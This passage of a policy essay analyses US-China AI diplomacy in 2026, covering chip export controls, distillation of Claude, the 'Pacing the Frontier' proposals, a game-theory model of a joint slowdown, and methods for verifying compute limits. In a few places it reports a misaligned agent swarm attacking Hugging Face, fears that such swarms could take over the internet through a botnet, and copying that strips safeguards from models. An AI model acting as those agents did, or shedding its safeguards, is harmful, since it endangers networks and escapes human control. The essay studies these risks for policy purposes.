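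Anthropic says its own research shows that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The claim is plausible but not publicly demonstrated, because Anthropic gives no figures and does not describe the experiments.

In April, Kratsios wrote that copying lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, describes safeguards that fail to carry over. Kratsios also complained about losing the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

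A Chinese company can add its own safeguards after copying another model, and a company that builds a model from scratch can neglect them. An experiment could help separate the effect of copying from the effect of neglect. Researchers could train one version of an open model on Claude's answers and another on a similar amount of other material, then give both the same dangerous requests. They could publish how often each version refused without publishing any harmful answers. Officials in Beijing would also have reason to read the results, since people in China use Chinese models more than Americans do.

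Safeguards on the original model can also make copying harder. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's researchers then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

### When defence looks like preparation for attack

The disputes over chips and models are what scholars of international relations call a "security dilemma," in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe.

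| Measure | Why one side thinks it needs it | What the other side may see |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on chips and rented computing | To keep better AI from a rival's army and hackers | A plan to keep China weak |
| Early access to Mythos for chosen defenders | To repair banks and networks before criminals strike | A country fixing its own flaws so that it can attack at less risk |
| Chinese copying of American models | To catch up despite the chip limits | Theft that also equips hackers |
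| China's drive for its own chips | To escape a supplier that may cut it off | Preparation to withstand sanctions in a war |

Chip limits and copying also reinforce each other. The limits make copying more attractive, because companies short of computing power gain the most from it. Copying makes the limits less effective, so Washington tightens them. This makes Chen's charge that "relevant countries" use their lead to hold others back seem more justified, and China puts more money into its own chips. Bessent says an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. Amodei also supports chip controls, so Chinese officials hear the same man ask for a slowdown and for restrictions on their companies.

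The American agencies' September advisory recommends that companies secretly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, which could cause trouble for safety work. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want companies to treat safety researchers differently and tell them about any change. But a Chinese researcher who sends a model thousands of test questions through an account in Singapore looks just like someone trying to copy the model. If the company deliberately gives that account poor answers, the test is worthless, and the researcher may never find out why. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a short list of named testers, though Washington would have to trust them not to pass the answers on.

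Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to Chinese state television, has warned that talks on AI safety could become another way to contain China. The account does not set policy, but the difficulty it raises is real. If the two sides agreed on what makes a model dangerous, Washington could later use the definition to justify banning Chinese models that met it. If Chinese experts explained which chips their safety tests need, American officials would learn which further restrictions would hurt China. The United States could promise not to use the talks this way, but China could not check whether American officials kept the promise.

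### Two summits and a scandal

The two governments kept meeting despite these disputes. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, eleven days after the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the presidents agreed on the incident channel the same week.

A harder test began on 29 October, when it became public that American intelligence suspected China's Ministry of State Security, which Chen heads, of recruiting a woman Huang was in a relationship with. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026) reports that she was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that American officials were investigating over possible sales to China. Huang admitted an affair, and Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, after reports of a second affair. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion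 about whether the woman was a spy, and Beijing denied that she was.

Each side took the affair as confirmation of its suspicions. Members of Congress from both parties used it to demand tighter chip controls. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Washington was inventing spy stories "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (quoted in Yadav, *Jensen Huang controversy intensifies US-China AI chip debate ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). The new rule on rented computing followed four days later.

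Trump chose not to make an issue of it. "I don't know that she is a spy," he told reporters, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump Open to Nvidia's Huang Return, Doubts China 'Spy'*, and he defended selling some chips to China. Bessent said the matter did not come up with Xi. According to Jones Day, the Commerce Department formally issued the rule on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Xi still received Trump warmly and told him the two countries should manage their differences.

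The talks may have survived for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, and Xi did not want the summit he was hosting to fail. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The summits show that the two governments can talk about AI during a chip dispute. Nobody had asked China to make a burdensome commitment, so whether it would accept one during such a dispute remains unknown.

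### Whether chips belong in the talks

American officials want to keep chips out of the dialogue, and so do Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander. The events of November support their position. If the talks had depended on chip policy, Beijing would have had to consider walking out that month, and it would face the same decision after every new chip rule.

The opposing argument is that China will never accept binding limits while the chip controls last. Limiting the training of more capable models largely means limiting computing power, which the United States already restricts for China alone. China would be unlikely to accept a freeze that preserved the gap those restrictions helped create without asking for them to be eased.

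Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different agreements. A warning about a runaway agent or a better test for biological weapons knowledge would be useful whatever chips China can buy, so tying either to chip controls would put it at risk without any benefit. An agreement to hold back more capable models, however, should cover chips, since they would be most of what the two sides were negotiating about.

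Even then, a deal over chips would be hard to design. More H200s would be a poor offer, given how few China has ordered. Beijing would value better chips more, but they would speed up the development the agreement was meant to restrain. Congress is moving towards tighter controls, so Trump might be unable to deliver what he offered, and a later president could reverse it. China might also keep building its own chip industry regardless, since it could not know how long looser controls would last.

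A smaller exchange would be easier. Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips for safety evaluation as well as for training. The new rule already exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so the Commerce Department can distinguish between uses. It could also issue licences for Chinese laboratories to rent computing above the threshold, solely for safety tests, in data centres that American companies run and monitor. China would receive no chips, and the operator could cut off a customer that started training a model. Some Chinese companies would refuse to run their unreleased models on American machines, but those that publish their models would have little reason to keep them secret before release.

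Keeping chips out of the AI talks will be harder over the next few months than it was at the summits. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the 90 days began on 19 November, data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold will need licences by 17 February, and some customers may lose computing power they have used for years. If Chinese officials still come to the talks after that, the case for keeping the two issues separate will be much stronger.

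## The proposal to slow frontier AI jointly

Under the agreements of 2026, American and Chinese companies can still build more capable models as fast as their chips allow. Over the summer, people inside the leading American companies began asking for the means to arrange a joint slowdown. This would require far more than a warning line or a round of talks, because each government would have to delay something it wants and believe that its rival was doing the same.

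### The employees' letter

At the end of July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The count later passed 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

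The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague, which helped people with different views sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger.

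The signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, according to one rough count based on LinkedIn figures. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Leaders of two fierce competitors had therefore said publicly that they might need outside help to slow down.

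Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. A government can solve this problem for companies on its own territory by making one rule for all of them, but no authority can do so for the United States and China.

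### Amodei's essay and the chip controls

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

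He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He believes today's models are capable enough for this, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. They would need government support to do so, because competition law may forbid such agreements. The last step would be to coordinate with China.

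The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of agreement with China, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, strengthening protection against model theft, and taking measures against distillation. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

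This makes sense as advice to Washington, because a country two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead cannot. But it is a poor offer to Beijing. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

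Washington can bargain with the controls only if it would ease them in return for Chinese restraint, and Amodei wants to keep them. This weakens one defense his supporters could offer, that the controls give Washington something to bargain with. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case, that a longer American lead would gain time and increase US leverage in negotiations.

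### A plan for the September talks

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed an agenda for pursuing the idea before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, take questions, and then ask directly whether China is willing to develop ways of pacing AI.

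The proposal calls for five results from the talks. The two governments would set up an "AI red phone" and define which threats are serious enough to justify slowing down. They would set a date for a working group on pacing and declare that research on keeping AI under human control should be public. Afterwards, the two presidents would issue a joint statement about loss of control.

Publishing the research is the most original of these. The think tank argues that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping better control methods secret, because a rival without them may build something neither country can control. It would want the United States to share some safety practices even if China published nothing, since Chinese companies might build them into models that people everywhere download. The argument is persuasive for methods that only improve safety, but some control methods also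 make a model more useful, and companies would be slower to share those.

The plan requires both sides to understand how serious the danger is, but not to trust each other. The think tank thinks Beijing has a selfish reason to listen, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten Party rule. It suspects that Chinese leaders fear a rushed American model more than their own companies' products. This is an inference about Chinese thinking, and Chan's account, in which Chinese policymakers see runaway AI as still far off, is evidence against it.

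The plan also discusses a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as China's conditions for the talks. The first condition was to distinguish security threats from technological competition, and the second was that Washington first prove that any rules bind American companies just as much. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, an Illinois law that requires independent audits, and what it calls a secret licensing system for American frontier models, from which Chinese open-weight models are exempt. But the audits do not begin until 2028, and a secret system proves little to Beijing because CCTV had asked for public rules.

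The talks did lead to an incident channel, which is a version of the red phone, and to a promise of another exchange in November. The reported announcements do not define a threat that would justify a slowdown or mention pacing.

### The refusals

Bessent had rejected a pause on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." According to the Center for American Progress, the hopeful reading is that Chinese cooperation might change his position, and the other is that he would refuse regardless.

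Trump's refusal gives less reason for hope. When reporters asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, then the Republican Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not lead the way on AI safety rules, according to Chen's Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The posts calling the danger a hoax followed on Monday.

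The same administration had already delayed American models, though. Besides the June suspension of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune reports. So Trump's officials will hold back a finished model that looks dangerous, but Trump refuses to limit the development of new ones.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected more specifically that the United States does not trust China and cannot verify what it does. He probably had other reasons too. In May he told Fox Business (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*) that talks with China were worthwhile but would be "a little bit limited", because each country still had to protect itself against the other. He also saw no need for an American agency to approve models, and said that the real issue was Chinese models rather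 than "what the American labs do".

Beijing objected mainly to the terms. The Foreign Ministry alleged fearmongering, and Chen also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Global Times commentary that accused Amodei of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation omits his reasons for worrying but describes his position on chips fairly well.

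Chinese scholars had also questioned Anthropic's motives before the essay appeared. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing invites suspicion, but it has no bearing on whether AI can improve itself dangerously fast, which China's own safety framework now treats as a real possibility.

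### How beliefs about the danger decide the outcome

A hypothetical example helps separate the different causes of these refusals. Suppose each government can either slow its frontier AI development or continue at full speed. If only one slows down, it loses 10 points and the other gains 10. If neither slows down, neither gains on the other. Both lose 200 points if a catastrophe occurs, wherever it starts.

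Suppose a government believes that the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent if one side presses on and 10 percent if both do. If catastrophe means losing 200 points, the average loss is 12 points in the first case and 20 in the second. A government that doubts the danger might put the chances a tenth as high, at 0.6 and 1 percent. The table gives the average result for the government doing the calculation.

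| What happens | If it believes the danger is high | If it believes the danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It presses on alone | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 |
| Only the other presses on | −10 − 12 = −22 | −10 − 1.2 = −11.2 |
| Both press on | −20 | −2 |

A worried government does best by copying the other. If the other holds back, holding back gives 0 and pressing on gives −2. If the other presses on, pressing on gives −20 and holding back gives −22. Two worried governments could therefore both hold back or both press on, depending on what each expects. Even imperfect verification can lead both to hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the other is secretly pressing on is below one half.

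A doubting government presses on whatever the other does, since it gets 8.8 rather than 0 if the other holds back, and −2 rather than −11.2 if the other presses on. The other government can foresee this and will press on too, even if it is as worried as in the table, because −20 is still better than −22. It would hold back alone only if it thought catastrophe much more likely. For example, if it put the chance at 12 percent when one side presses on alone and 20 percent when both do, holding back would give −34 and pressing on −40. If the doubting government had proof that the worried one was holding back, it would only learn that it could get ahead. In this example, a government gains by pressing on alone only if it puts the chance of catastrophe in that case below 5 percent, because 5 percent of 200 equals the 10 points it would gain.

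The doubter still prefers both sides holding back, at 0, to both pressing on, at −2. It might accept a deal if inspectors could catch a breach early enough for the other side to resume before losing anything, because the doubter could then never press on alone for long. But if it also expects to win the race and gain 4 points even when both press on, racing is worth 4 − 2 = 2 points to it, more than the 0 it would get from a joint slowdown. In November Trump played down the danger and said China was a year behind. A president who believes both claims would reject a slowdown even with perfect inspection.

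Bessent's remark of 8 September is what a government worried about AI would say if it expected China to race. Evidence about what China would do could address his concern, but a response to Trump would have to show how dangerous AI is.

The example treats the two countries as equals, though the leader may be able to slow down for a while without being overtaken. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore control the pace of AI alone. The example also assumes that nothing goes wrong if both countries hold back, and it ignores what people lose when useful medicines or tools arrive later. Real governments can slow down by degrees and change course every few months, which makes cooperation easier because a government that cheats risks losing the other's restraint later. The example also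 leaves out competing companies and third countries, which make cooperation harder.

A more elaborate model by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute reaches a similar result, according to The New Indian Express. It also accounts for the gap between the two players and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is what Amodei's chip controls are meant to prevent. In the model, this case ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut.

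That is a good argument for the briefing the Center for American Progress wanted. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a Georgetown University research centre, said that honestly showing what Americans observe would be "a huge way to influence China". The briefing could fail if Chinese officials concluded that OpenAI was careless rather than that AI is dangerous. But it would cost much less than an inspection system, and the same evidence might persuade some doubters in Washington.

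### What inspectors could check

Sacks's objection matters most if both governments are worried, because verification could then decide the outcome. Researchers have studied five main ways to check compliance with a limit on AI development.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Registered chips that have gone missing | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Possible now for American designs, but not for chips made in China | How much computing power a country has, and where |
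| Inspecting data centres | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and often the purpose of the work | Satellites work now, but visits need consent | The layout and security of the site |
| Checking declared training runs | False accounts of how a company trained a model | Runs on undeclared chips | Research stage | Training data, code and the model itself |
| Checks built into chips | Forbidden work on a chip that has them | Older chips, and chips whose owners have tampered with them | Basic features exist, but not ones that would withstand a state | Little in theory, though owners may fear a hidden back door |
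| Evaluators inside companies | Broken promises that staff would notice | Secret projects elsewhere | Beginning at Anthropic, but not between rival states | Nearly everything |

Chips are the natural place to start because they are physical objects that few factories can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips designed by American companies, so records from TSMC and its customers would show how many exist. Outsiders would need access to Chinese factories to count Chinese chips. Even small errors would matter. If a register listed a million chips and inspectors could not find 2 percent of them, the missing 20,000 would be almost ten times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model.

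Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. A cluster of 100,000 700-watt chips needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, roughly what 50,000 American homes use. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need about 1.4 megawatts, which a factory could easily hide. Finding a data centre also reveals little about what it is doing. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

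Inspectors would need records to learn what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The company would declare its training runs and keep the data and code. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, ask which declared run each fingerprint belongs to, and repeat a small part of that run to see whether it produces the same result. If 5 percent of the registered chips were doing secret work, a random sample of only 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

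But this works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if the owner cannot falsify the fingerprints. Repeating part of a run also requires the model and its training data, which neither country would hand to the other. Engineers might repeat it in a sealed facility that both sides had examined and that revealed only whether the results matched, but nobody has yet built one that two rival states would trust.

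More secure chips would make records harder to falsify. A chip could sign a record of its own work, or refuse to join a cluster above an agreed size. But its owner has years to take it apart, and a state has the laboratories to do so. Beijing would also be reluctant to accept American chips that report on their users, and Washington would have no more reason to rely on reports from Chinese ones. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having built.

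In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined six ways to verify rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They combine features built into chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They conclude that states could eventually check such rules with confidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI are somewhat more hopeful about the near term, arguing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. The difficulty would then be political, because each country would have to let inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

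A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest rule to check, because there is no agreed way to measure the speed. Limiting chips would be an imperfect substitute. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, a company with a fixed number of chips could do the equivalent of twice as much training the next year. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

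People inside the company could see more, so Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access while a company develops a model. China could create such a role without a deal with Washington. The Americans would then have to decide whether to believe an evaluator who answers to Chinese law, and Chinese officials would have the same doubt about Americans stationed at Anthropic.

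### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Sacks is therefore right that the United States could not verify a general slowdown today. It could already partly verify a narrower rule, such as a cap on the size of new data centres, and the history of nuclear arms control suggests starting with such rules. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which satellites could count.

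Inspectors came later, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile to confirm it was not a banned type, but they could not take it apart. The two governments hardly trusted each other when they agreed to this, which supports the Center for American Progress's claim that trust is not a precondition for serious talks. The arrangement also shows that inspectors can sometimes confirm one fact without learning everything else.

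AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Plutonium and enriched uranium are radioactive and leave traces that inspectors can collect by wiping a wall with a cloth, while a training run leaves no similar trace. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, the chips that train a dangerous model can also recommend videos or design a drug. A company can also copy a finished model to another site in minutes, and destroying one copy leaves the others intact. The main advantage for inspectors is that few factories can make advanced chips.

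China also has less experience of such arrangements with Washington. It was never a party to the American-Soviet missile treaties, and it refuses three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals. But both countries admit international inspectors to their chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so foreign inspection of sensitive industrial sites is not new to either government.

Some American policy researchers want to begin preparing now. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Neither government would have to accept a limit to do this, though Trump might ask why he should fund ways to verify an agreement he does not intend to make. The best answer is that a later president may want the option, and the measures will take years to develop.

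The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after they agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests. The Senate did not approve the treaty for years, largely because critics doubted that the Americans could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments, and the treaty came into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar exercise on a much smaller scale, using a few hundred old chips in a data centre that holds no secrets. One team would hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work, and the other would try to find it.
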